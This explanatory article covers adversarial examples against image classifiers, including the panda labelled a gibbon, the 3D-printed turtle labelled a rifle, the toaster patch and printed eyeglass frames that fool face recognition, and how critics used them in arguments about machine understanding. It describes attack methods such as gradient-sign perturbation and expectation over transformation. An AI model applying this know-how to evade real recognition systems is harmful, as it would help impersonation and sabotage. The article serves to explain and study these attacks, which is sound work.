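# Adversarial examples as evidence against machine understanding in popular writing on AI, 2015 to 2019

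## What an adversarial example is and how a panda became a gibbon

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, or built from nothing, so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer. The change may be obvious, like stickers on a stop sign, or too small for a person to notice. Researchers have made adversarial examples for speech recognisers, spam filters and game-playing programs, but the best-known ones are pictures. Between 2015 and 2019, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly used a few of these pictures in books and essays to argue that AI does not understand what it sees and that people trust it too much. The most common were a panda that a program labelled a gibbon, a stop sign with stickers on it, and a toy turtle labelled a rifle.

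Some researchers who studied the attacks did not draw that conclusion. Some thought the programs were picking up real patterns that people cannot see, and others treated the attacks mainly as a security problem. Which view is better supported depends partly on exactly what the experimenters did. The panda is the easiest case to follow, because it needs only one formula and some arithmetic.

### What an image classifier computes

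An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, with a score for each label. The picture goes in as a row of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels on each side, a common size for classifiers of the 2010s, becomes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The labels often come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand categories, which researchers use to train and compare classifiers.

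A neural network turns input numbers into output scores through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, used in that arithmetic. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2015) explains training with a photograph of a banana. The training program feeds the photograph to the network and calculates how a tiny increase in each parameter would change the banana score. These rates of change make up the gradient. If a parameter has a gradient of −3.0, raising it by 0.0001 lowers the banana score by about 0.0003, so the program lowers that parameter a little. It adjusts all the parameters this way at once, up or down, which might raise the banana score from 30% to 34%, and then goes on to the next picture.

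A final step converts the raw scores to numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the whole list of labels. Each label's number is the classifier's confidence in that label. The word is slightly misleading, because ordinary training does not guarantee that a classifier with a confidence of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten on such pictures. The numbers also add up to 1 even when a picture shows nothing on the list.

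### The ostriches of 2013

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They tested the seemingly safe assumption that if a network labels a photograph correctly, it will also correctly label any photograph that differs from it imperceptibly. Given a picture x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding the exact answer is generally infeasible for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine that weighs the size of the change against the score for the wrong label.

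The routine found a visually near-identical adversarial example for every picture the researchers tried, on every network they studied, including AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They picked photographs at random, with no selection afterwards, and AlexNet labelled the altered versions "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest in an ordinary image file.

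Ordinary noise does nothing comparable. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Their calculated changes were about a sixteenth as strong, and the classifiers they targeted got none right. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, at least for these networks. (A direction here means a particular pattern of ups and downs across all the pixels.)

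The 2013 paper left open why such directions exist. It tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare yet lie close to nearly every picture, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals.

### The panda, step by step

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow search with a single calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They demonstrated it on GoogLeNet, which had just won several categories of the 2014 ImageNet contest. According to Codewords' *Neural networks are magical*, GoogLeNet's top five guesses included the correct label 94% of the time.

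Their method turns training around. Training holds the picture still and adjusts the parameters. The attack holds the parameters still and adjusts the picture, and Karpathy points out that the same code does both jobs. The formula for the adjustment is

η = ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the photograph of the panda, y is the right label and θ stands for the network's parameters. J is the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low score, and training works by reducing it. ∇x J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each number in the picture, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. ε (epsilon) sets how far each number in the picture may move. η (eta) is the perturbation the attacker adds to the picture, which moves each number by ε in the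 direction that raises the loss.

With ε at 0.007, the label went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The figures are in the original illustration and in the caption to a reprint of it in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

The change was about the smallest that an ordinary image file can record. Such a file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and 0.007 is roughly one step on that scale after GoogLeNet converts the file into decimals. Goodfellow described an even smaller change in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later article for a general audience. He wrote that the team had altered the 32-bit decimals that enter the network by too little to change the 8-bit version used for publication. If that is right, the two pandas in the famous figure are identical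 as printed, and a reader who gave GoogLeNet the published "gibbon" would be giving it an ordinary panda. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in their review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, that the patch of coloured static between the two pandas is amplified for display.

The formula as printed pushes the picture away from the right label but doesn't specify "gibbon" or any other label as the result. A small variant, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, lets the attacker choose the result, as Szegedy and colleagues had done with their ostriches. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, describes the panda perturbation as calculated to produce "gibbon", so the team may have used the variant, though this doesn't affect the argument.

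The 99.3% made a strong impression on later writers, but high confidence on strange input was common. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, it gave some digit more than 50% confidence on 98.35% of them, and its average confidence on those was 92.8%. Errors like the panda's were also easy to produce. With ε at 0.25, the same one-step method made that kind of classifier misread 89.4% of MNIST test digits at an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

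### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a change as small as 0.007 per number can matter by starting with a linear model, the simplest kind of classifier. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker slightly raises every input with a positive weight and slightly lowers every input with a negative one, each change increases the score.

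Karpathy illustrates this with a model that has only ten inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. The model gives one example a score of −3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of class 0. Moving every input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 0.5 to the score ten times. This raises the score to +2 and the probability of class 1 from 5% to 88%.

Half a unit is a big change when the inputs are numbers like 2 and −1. But a picture has far more than ten inputs. If there are n inputs, the weights have an average size of m, and each input moves by ε, then the score shifts by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

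In a linear model with 150,528 inputs, suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The weight size is a round number for illustration, not GoogLeNet's. With ε at 0.007, the aligned change shifts the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If a coin toss instead decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.007, most of the changes cancel. The remaining shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. Each input changes by as much as before, but the effect is almost 400 times smaller.

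To see how this changes a probability, suppose a two-class model initially gives the first class a probability of 95%. The standard conversion from a score s to a probability is 1/(1 + e^−s), so 95% corresponds to a score of about 2.94.

| Change to each of the 150,528 inputs | Typical shift in the score | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% |
| 0.007 up or down at random | 0.03 either way | 94.9% to 95.1% |
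| 0.007, all aligned against the first class | −10.5 | 0.05% |

The model assigns a probability of 99.95% to the wrong class. An aligned change of only 0.002 per input would have been enough to raise that probability above 50%.

Real linear models do behave like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when the digits were altered by 0.25 per pixel. Szegedy and colleagues had already found adversarial examples for linear digit classifiers in 2013. Karpathy trained a linear classifier on ImageNet and fooled it by adding a fraction of its goldfish weights to pictures of other things, though it was only 3% accurate to begin with. Linear models therefore share the weakness with deep networks, the many-layered kind that popular writers mostly had in mind. Goodfellow and colleagues called criticism of deep networks for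 this weakness "somewhat misguided", because a deep network can at least in principle represent a function that resists the attack, and a shallow linear model cannot.

Designers build deep networks largely out of linear pieces, which are easier to train. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) argued that this makes the networks linear enough for the same sum to apply, even though they are not linear overall.

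### Attacks without access, and the first defence

The panda example was a white-box attack, meaning the experimenters had GoogLeNet's parameters and could compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's inner workings and can at most observe its outputs. This is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool others, a property called transfer.

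Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves of 30,000 and training separate networks on each. They altered digits by the smallest amount that fooled a first-half network every time, and these digits fooled a second-half network of the same design only 5.9% of the time. When the same changes were scaled up by a bit more than half, the figure rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength caused errors 2.7% of the time. Transfer in this experiment was therefore partial and depended heavily on the size of the changes.

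The linear account offers an explanation for why an adversarial example made for one model can fool another. Models that learn the same task from similar data should arrive at similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights will roughly line up with the other's. Goodfellow and colleagues looked at adversarial digits that both a deep network and a simple linear one got wrong, and found that the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. OpenAI describes how an attacker can exploit this by sending inputs to the target system, training a substitute on the labels it returns, and using full access to the substitute to craft examples that may also fool the target.

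The obvious defence is adversarial training, which is training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. In the 2014 version, half the training loss came from ordinary digits and half from newly attacked ones. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%.

Researchers now usually report such results as robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. The figure means little unless the limit and the attack are also given. By this measure the digit network went from 10.6% to 82.1%, at a limit of 0.25 per pixel. The second figure overstates the network's robustness, because robust accuracy is supposed to cover the worst change within the limit, and one quick attack does not necessarily find it. A stronger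 method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and brings the image back inside the limit after each. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that early adversarial training, which some had thought robust even against white-box attacks, turned out to rely on gradient masking. The training had flattened the gradient, so attackers could no longer use it to work out how to change an image, but many of the errors remained and could be found by other methods.

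### Whether linearity is the whole story

Later researchers accepted the arithmetic for linear models but disputed how far it explains deep networks. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) called the formal argument unconvincing and described classes of images on which even linear models are not vulnerable to adversarial examples. In their alternative explanation, natural images lie on something like a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. The boundary between two classes can separate the images on the sheet well but tilt so far that it runs almost alongside the sheet. A small change that moves an image off the sheet can then take it across the boundary. Penalising large weights during training reduces the tilt.

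A related objection is that the worked example above used weights of 0.01 only for convenience. Training that favours smaller weights would shrink the aligned shift in proportion, so a large number of inputs does not by itself make a model fragile. Karpathy saw something similar in his linear classifiers. Stronger penalties on the weights made them harder to fool, but his smoothest classifier had only 1.6% accuracy, compared with 3% for his best.

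*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tests this assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave exactly like a linear model within a small region and switch to a different one across its border. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every border along a straight line between two pictures. If the linear account were strictly true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs), the line between the two crossed many regions, and typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The results also contradicted a looser version of the account, in which the network is only roughly linear between the two pictures, because the gradient at the original picture differed from the gradients along the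 line by more than 250% on average. Adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines. The more robust networks were therefore the more linear ones, which fits poorly with a theory that blames adversarial examples on excessive linearity.

This is strong evidence against the explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues framed it, but their attack still works just as often. The method uses only the signs of the gradient's components, and enough of those can be right even when the sizes are far off. Many small changes could then add up even if the network is quite nonlinear between the original image and the altered one, although Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test this.

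There is still no agreed replacement. Gorton and Lewis (2025) acknowledge this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and propose that the cause, or a large part of it, is superposition, which lets a network represent more features than it has internal dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Because of the overlap, activating one feature also slightly activates others. Natural pictures activate few features at a time, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once so that their interference adds up in the same direction.

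Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks in which they could control the overlap. With no overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The transfer rate also depended on the overlaps, rising from 5% between networks that had arranged their features differently to 98% between networks that had arranged them alike. The pattern in image classifiers was similar but less clear. A perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", roughly as the overlaps predicted. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause the weakness, and say that other causes probably contribute. In their account, the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive, and linearity lets an attacker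 find those directions with a gradient. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a different explanation, the very high dimension of the sets of inputs that a network treats as the same thing.

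## The turtle, the toaster and other images that reached the press

The panda is an awkward image for a general audience because its two versions look the same. Most of the images that journalists picked up between late 2014 and 2019 had something readers could see, such as a pattern of stripes, a gaudy pair of glasses, a toy turtle or a sticker. Researchers made all of them in laboratories, usually with full access to the system they were attacking.

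### Stripes labelled a school bus

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for fooling images, which show people nothing recognisable but which a classifier labels with high confidence. The usual attack instead alters a photograph imperceptibly. Their main target was a public copy of AlexNet that correctly labelled 57.4% of ordinary photographs.

An evolutionary search produced the images. The program kept the highest-scoring picture so far for each of the thousand ImageNet labels. It repeatedly took one of these pictures, changed it at random and showed the result to AlexNet. The new picture replaced the current best for any label on which it scored higher. This search used only AlexNet's confidence scores, so in principle an outsider could run it against someone else's classifier, given enough queries. A different method, which followed the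 gradient and so needed full access to the network, also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that scored 99.99% confidence.

The breeding worked better when the program drew patterns than when it changed each pixel independently. Independent changes produced pictures that looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the network's median confidence in them across the thousand labels was only 21.59%, although it reached 99% for 45 labels. The other method used small formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour, which tend to produce symmetry and repetition. With these, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The formulas also produced the stripes that AlexNet labelled a school bus with over 99% confidence.

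People who knew the label could often see features of the object in the pattern. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many of the pictures repeated one element over and over, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell a little. They concluded that networks tend to learn parts and textures rather than the overall structure of an object, since a network that had learned how many ears a fox has should be less confident in a picture with dozens. Popular accounts mostly left this out, although it bears more directly than anything else in the paper on whether the network understood what it saw.

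The images transferred inconsistently between networks. Two ImageNet networks with the same design but different random starting points gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same label to about one image in five.

Nguyen and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network with 9,000 fooling images as an extra category, and its median confidence in newly bred images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of the gain came from the network learning to recognize how the images were drawn. When shown 70 patterned pictures that people had bred on a website to look like real things, it put 45 of them in the "fooling" category too. On handwritten digits, fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference.

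### Glasses that cost 22 cents

Tiny changes are nearly useless for an attack in front of a camera. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that they could fool a face-recognition network every time by changing the pixels of a face by 1.7 on average, if they could edit the image file. But printing and scanning a perturbation shifted its pixels by 22.9 on average, which would obscure such a small change. So they put a larger change on eyeglass frames, which people already wear.

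The attack was white-box. Starting from frames of a single colour, a program adjusted the colours along the gradient for up to 300 steps, using about 30 photographs of the wearer. At each step it shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern would still work if the glasses slipped. It also penalised abrupt changes in colour, which cameras blur, and colours that the printer could not reproduce. The researchers printed the pattern on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it to real frames.

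They attacked two networks adapted from a leading face-recognition system, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Three of the researchers were among those people and wore the glasses. To "dodge", a wearer only had to avoid being recognised, and this worked in 80% to 100% of photographs. The 80% was Sharif's result against the smaller network, and he needed bigger frames because the ordinary ones had failed in every photograph. Impersonating a particular person, chosen at random, was less reliable. The last column below counts only photographs in which the network's confidence passed a minimum that an operator might require, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

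| People the network knew | Wearer | Target | Labelled as the target | Same, with a minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bauer | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Bhagavatula | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Sharif | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Bauer | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Bhagavatula | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Sharif | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

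All this happened in a room without outside windows, with the wearers at a fixed distance from the camera and keeping a neutral expression. These conditions are fairly close to those at a door with a face scanner, but not to those of a street camera.

Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service, which they had trained on ten people. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. For this attack they only edited image files and did not print the glasses. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) later produced sturdier, less conspicuous frames.

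### A turtle that is a rifle from most angles

The glasses had to work only from the front. An object that people can pick up and turn is harder to make adversarial, because ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) describes a picture of a cat that InceptionV3, a Google classifier, labelled a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 undid the attack. The linear account would explain this, since moving the picture even slightly lines the changes up with the wrong weights, and many of their effects cancel out.

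Some people took this fragility as reassurance. OpenAI was replying to a claim, made the week before, that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because they see everything from several distances and angles. The answer was to include the distances and angles in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their version "expectation over transformation". It searches for the altered colouring x′ that makes this average as high as possible:

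E over t ∼ T of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the object's original colouring and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. T is a range of viewing conditions, t is one of them drawn at random, and t(x′) is the picture a camera would take of the altered object under those conditions. P is the classifier's confidence in y for that picture, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily to penalise a visible difference. E is the average over all the conditions.

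For the turtle, the calculation went roughly like this:

1. A graphics program drew a computer model of the turtle in a batch of 40 views. It turned the model to any angle, moved it nearer or farther, and varied the light and the background. It also simulated camera noise and the 3D printer's errors in colour.
2. InceptionV3 scored each view for "rifle".
3. Each pixel in a view is a weighted sum of points on the turtle's surface, so the program could follow the gradient back from the pixels to the surface.
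4. The program averaged the gradients over the batch, adjusted the colouring a little and repeated the process with some new views.

A patch of colour that raises the rifle score from the left but lowers it from everywhere else does not raise the average score. Colours that raise the score from most directions build up over many rounds. Athalye and colleagues found that fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally requires a more noticeable perturbation.

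They then printed the turtle, along with a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each while walking round it and moving it up and down. InceptionV3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31, and a baseball in 10. It labelled unaltered prints correctly every time. In simulation, the average success rate across 200 combinations of object and label was 83.4%. The attack was white-box throughout. The label "rifle", which did much to make the turtle famous, was chosen at random from the list of labels.

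Few readers would have learned of the 82% figure. Athalye belonged to a group of MIT students called LabSix, whose announcement, *Physical objects that fool neural nets*, described a turtle "classified at every viewpoint" as a rifle. Two days later, Boing Boing's *Google's AI thinks this turtle is a rifle* (2017) reprinted the sentence. Quartz reported a success rate of "more than 90%" for the turtle and nearly 100% for the printed objects in general. The caption to the paper's opening illustration also makes the "every viewpoint" claim, so the journalists did not invent it. The numbers may have changed between the first draft and the final version of 2018, but the final version supports only "from most angles".

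### The toaster sticker

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed doesn't have to limit how visible a change is. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, Google, December 2017) describes a variant of the turtle method that produces an adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern that changes a classifier's label when someone places it in a scene. The program varied the photograph behind the patch as well as the patch's position, size and angle, so that a single patch would work in scenes not used to make it. Anyone could then print the patch without knowing how to compute one.

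In their demonstration, a classifier called VGG16 labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed next to the banana, the classifier labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers had trained that patch on five networks, including VGG16, so this was a white-box attack. For a black-box test, they trained a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. They plotted success against patch size, using 400 photographs for each size. A patch meant to work in any scene and on an unseen network had to be much larger than one made for a single picture and a known network. Still, the patches did far better than a pasted-in picture of a real toaster. The printed patch also had some effect on Demitasse, a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a good part of the picture.

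A classifier has to give one label to a whole photograph, even when the photograph shows several things, and Brown and colleagues think it therefore learns to pick the most prominent one. Their patch was more prominent to the network than any real object. They expected a detector, which labels each object in a scene separately, to label the patch a toaster and leave the other labels unchanged. On that reading, the classifier mislabelled the patch rather than the banana, whereas InceptionV3 mislabelled the turtle itself as a rifle. Calling the patch a toaster is still an error, since people see a swirl of colour that only somewhat resembles one. The banana went unlabelled more because of the one-label rule.

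### From strange perception to hacking

The first coverage was about seeing, a theme it took from the researchers. Nguyen and colleagues presented their images as evidence of "differences between human vision and current DNNs" (deep neural networks). Slashdot's *Research Highlights How AI Sees* appeared on 17 December 2014 under the user name anguyen8, which matches the start of Nguyen's e-mail address in the paper. The post's answer to whether networks see as people do was "Nope." It also described networks as calling television static a school bus with 99.99% confidence, which seems to confuse the static images with the patterned ones, which fooled networks far more successfully. In January 2015, Wired ran the pictures under the headline "Simple Pictures That State-of-the-Art AI Still Can't Recognize". The headline has the experiment backwards, because most of the pictures contained nothing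 to recognise and the network's mistake was to recognise something anyway.

The longest early treatment, Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015), by David Berreby, compared the networks' answers to those of an extraterrestrial. Berreby worried that people did not understand the machines, and so could not stop a strange error from happening again, but he did not conclude that the machines failed to understand. He also allowed that the networks might be noticing something real, as a bee sees patterns on a flower that people cannot. The article includes a small black-box test in which Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, pointed a phone app at the wavy lines that AlexNet had labelled a starfish, and the app gave the same label. Clune told Berreby that networks "all kind of agree what a school bus looks like", though AlexNet and GoogLeNet had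 agreed on only about a fifth of the images.

By 2016 security had become the main concern. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* opens with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums but was reading the faces of his audience, and compares him to AI that gives right answers "without truly understanding the information". Nearly all of the rest concerns attackers. It describes voice commands hidden in noise, the interest of the US Army, and a black-box attack that succeeded up to 84.24% of the time on a network the researchers had trained on a commercial platform. It also quotes a sceptic, Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University. She said that someone who could tamper with a car's camera feed would not need subtle perturbations, and she doubted that a car's low-resolution camera would pick up faint marks on a sign. The physical attacks of 2017 partly overcame her second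 objection by using changes large enough for a camera to record.

Writers treated the glasses almost purely as a security matter. *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems* (2016), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, introduced the study in two sentences and then quoted its abstract. One of those sentences describes the frames as "printed with elements of other people's faces", which is wrong, or at best loose, because the program had calculated the colours from a plain starting pattern.

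Coverage of the turtle combined warnings about security with claims about what neural networks lack. *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, a news item from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, suggested that the method could make a bomb pass for a tomato and also called the work proof that "something is broken with how neural networks work". Quartz asked four companies whether their image-recognition services were protected. Amazon said its algorithms were resistant, Facebook was looking into defences but had not put any in place, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment. The same article said that the algorithms "don't fully understand what they're looking at". It then quoted Athalye as saying "we really don't understand what's going on", by which he meant that researchers don't understand the networks. Someone reading quickly could easily mistake his remark for expert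 support for the article's claim about the algorithms.

Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, by Dana Smith, came out in early 2018 and covered both the turtle and the toaster. Most of the article is about hacking. Athalye speculates about a self-driving car that ignores a stop sign, and Brown explains why his patch had to stand out. Smith writes that the patch works in any lighting or orientation, although Brown and colleagues advise anyone who prints it to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, says AI is open to such tricks because "the machine doesn't understand the scene as a whole" and lacks a grasp of causes and of "who's doing what to whom and why".

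Neither Athalye nor Brown had tested whether their classifiers knew what a toaster is for. The classifiers could only return labels from a list, which couldn't show whether they had that knowledge. Marcus may be right about those networks, but he was adding an interpretation to the experiments. Smith's article presented that interpretation alongside the experiments as the reason they worked, and the critics' books and essays later argued for it at length.

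The security framing lasted until the end of the decade. MIT Technology Review's *How we might protect ourselves from malicious AI* (2019) printed the panda above a report on making models harder to manipulate. Communications of the ACM's *Hidden Messages Fool AI* warned of cars that ignore stop signs and smart speakers that turn harmless phrases into malware. In October 2019, Nature published Douglas Heaven's feature *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool*, with a summary line about researchers trying to fix the flaws of neural networks. Nguyen, by then an assistant professor at Auburn University, was one of its main sources. His local business magazine, Business Alabama, followed up with *How Much Should You Trust AI?*, an article on how far people should rely on such networks once they were driving cars.

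## The case that a fooled machine does not understand what it sees

Four writers did most to turn the misread pictures into an argument about understanding. François Chollet worked at Google and wrote Keras, a software library for building neural networks. Gary Marcus was the psychologist Scientific American had quoted on the turtle and the toaster. His co-author Ernest Davis was a computer scientist at New York University who worked on common-sense reasoning. Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, was at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute. The researchers who made the panda had connected the pictures with understanding before any of these four did.

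### A Potemkin village

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, the painted house-fronts that a Russian minister supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great as she travelled past. The classifier does well on naturally occurring pictures, just as the fronts look convincing from the road. An attacker who uses other kinds of pictures is like someone who leaves the road and looks behind the fronts.

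Computer vision researchers also had a practical reason to be disappointed. They often used a network's internal numbers to measure how alike two pictures look, assuming that similar pictures produce similar numbers. The panda picture and its altered copy look the same to a person, but the network's numbers for them correspond to different animals, so the measure is unreliable.

At the end of the paper, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that labelling test pictures correctly does not imply that models "truly understand the tasks we have asked them to perform". One of their experiments gives an idea of what they meant. They attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a high score only to pictures close to a pattern it has learned. It misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. They considered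 low confidence the correct response to a picture that a network does not "understand" (the quotation marks are theirs). But RBF networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions that could resist attack proved hard to train.

The same paper's remark that criticism of deep networks is "somewhat misguided" is consistent with the Potemkin comparison. The comparison was about classifiers as people had trained them, including shallow ones, while the remark was about what deep networks could do in principle. To resist small changes, a classifier must give the same answer everywhere in a small region around each picture, yet give different answers to different pictures. A linear model can't do this because its score changes at the same rate everywhere, but a network with at least one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that such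 a network can match practically any function as closely as one likes, if it has enough units.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right function. Ordinary training isn't designed to find it, since it rewards correct answers on the training pictures and has no term for resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore thought better training might fix the weakness. But they allowed that someone could instead conclude that the models themselves were "intrinsically flawed", which is closer to what the critics went on to argue.

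### Chollet and the smiling rock

Chollet published his version in *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog adapted from his textbook for programmers. He describes a deep-learning model as a long chain of simple, smooth geometric operations that together turn pictures into labels, and compares it to someone uncrumpling a ball of paper one small movement at a time. The model learns from a dense set of examples and does well on new cases close to them, which he calls local generalisation. People are also capable of "extreme generalization", or adapting to situations unlike any they have met. He writes that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people who know physics can work out the answer and succeed within a few attempts.

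Chollet uses the panda relabelled as a gibbon to warn readers against attributing minds to models. People attribute minds so easily that a smiley face drawn on a rock is enough to make the rock seem happy. When a model captions a photograph well, people assume it understands the photograph, and are then surprised when a slightly unusual picture produces an absurd caption. Chollet takes the panda example as evidence that models are brittle and that they label pictures in a way that is very different from human perception. He concludes that they have no understanding of their input, "at least not in any human sense".

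The panda example is good evidence that image classifiers are brittle and that they differ from human vision. Chollet's main argument that models lack understanding does not depend on adversarial examples. He argues that people's understanding of images and language comes from living in a body, and that a model has no such experience.

Chollet also overstates how brittle these models are. He writes that models shown "anything that deviates from their training data" will break in the most absurd ways. But the digit classifier of Szegedy and colleagues was still right about half the time on images with heavy random noise, which deviate from the training data. His view of deep learning's limits is also partly out of date, since he thought no amount of data would enable a deep-learning model to write software from a product description, which AI models now do routinely.

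### Marcus and the limits of the training data

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus set out ten concerns about the method. The ninth was that its answers "often cannot be fully trusted", because systems that do well on most of a subject are still easy to fool. His examples included the stripes labelled a school bus, lightly defaced stop signs taken for speed limit signs, and the turtle taken for a rifle. He added a parking sign covered in stickers, which a captioning program had described as a well-stocked refrigerator, and a British police program that had trouble telling nudes from sand dunes. Nobody had designed the parking sign or the dunes to fool a machine, but Marcus treated deliberate attacks and ordinary mistakes as evidence of the same weakness. He noted that researchers had not found a robust solution in four years of active work.

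Marcus saw networks' vulnerability to fooling as an extension of a problem with the way they generalise. In 1997 he had trained small networks to repeat numbers written in binary, showing them only even ones. The networks could then repeat some even numbers they had not seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, a network would output 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the training had never required a network to produce a 1 there. A person would have picked up the rule at once. Marcus concluded that networks can fill gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond the region those examples cover, which he called the training space.

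Some of his best evidence came from outside vision. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen programs that answer questions about a passage of text. Adding an irrelevant sentence to each passage lowered the programs' average accuracy from 75% to 36%. One passage was about the Super Bowl, and the added sentence gave the jersey number of a fictional quarterback in a different game.

Marcus also discussed Breakout, an Atari game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A widely shared video had credited one program with realising that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious then showed that a more efficient successor to that program failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus argued that it was therefore misleading to say such programs had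 a concept of a wall or paddle.

The same researchers had built schema networks, an alternative that represents causes explicitly, and these coped with several of the changes to Breakout. This strengthens the critics' case because it suggests that a system with something like the missing concepts does better where ordinary networks fail. The evidence is limited, though, since schema networks apparently couldn't handle a wide range of games as the Atari programs could, and Breakout is much simpler than a photograph.

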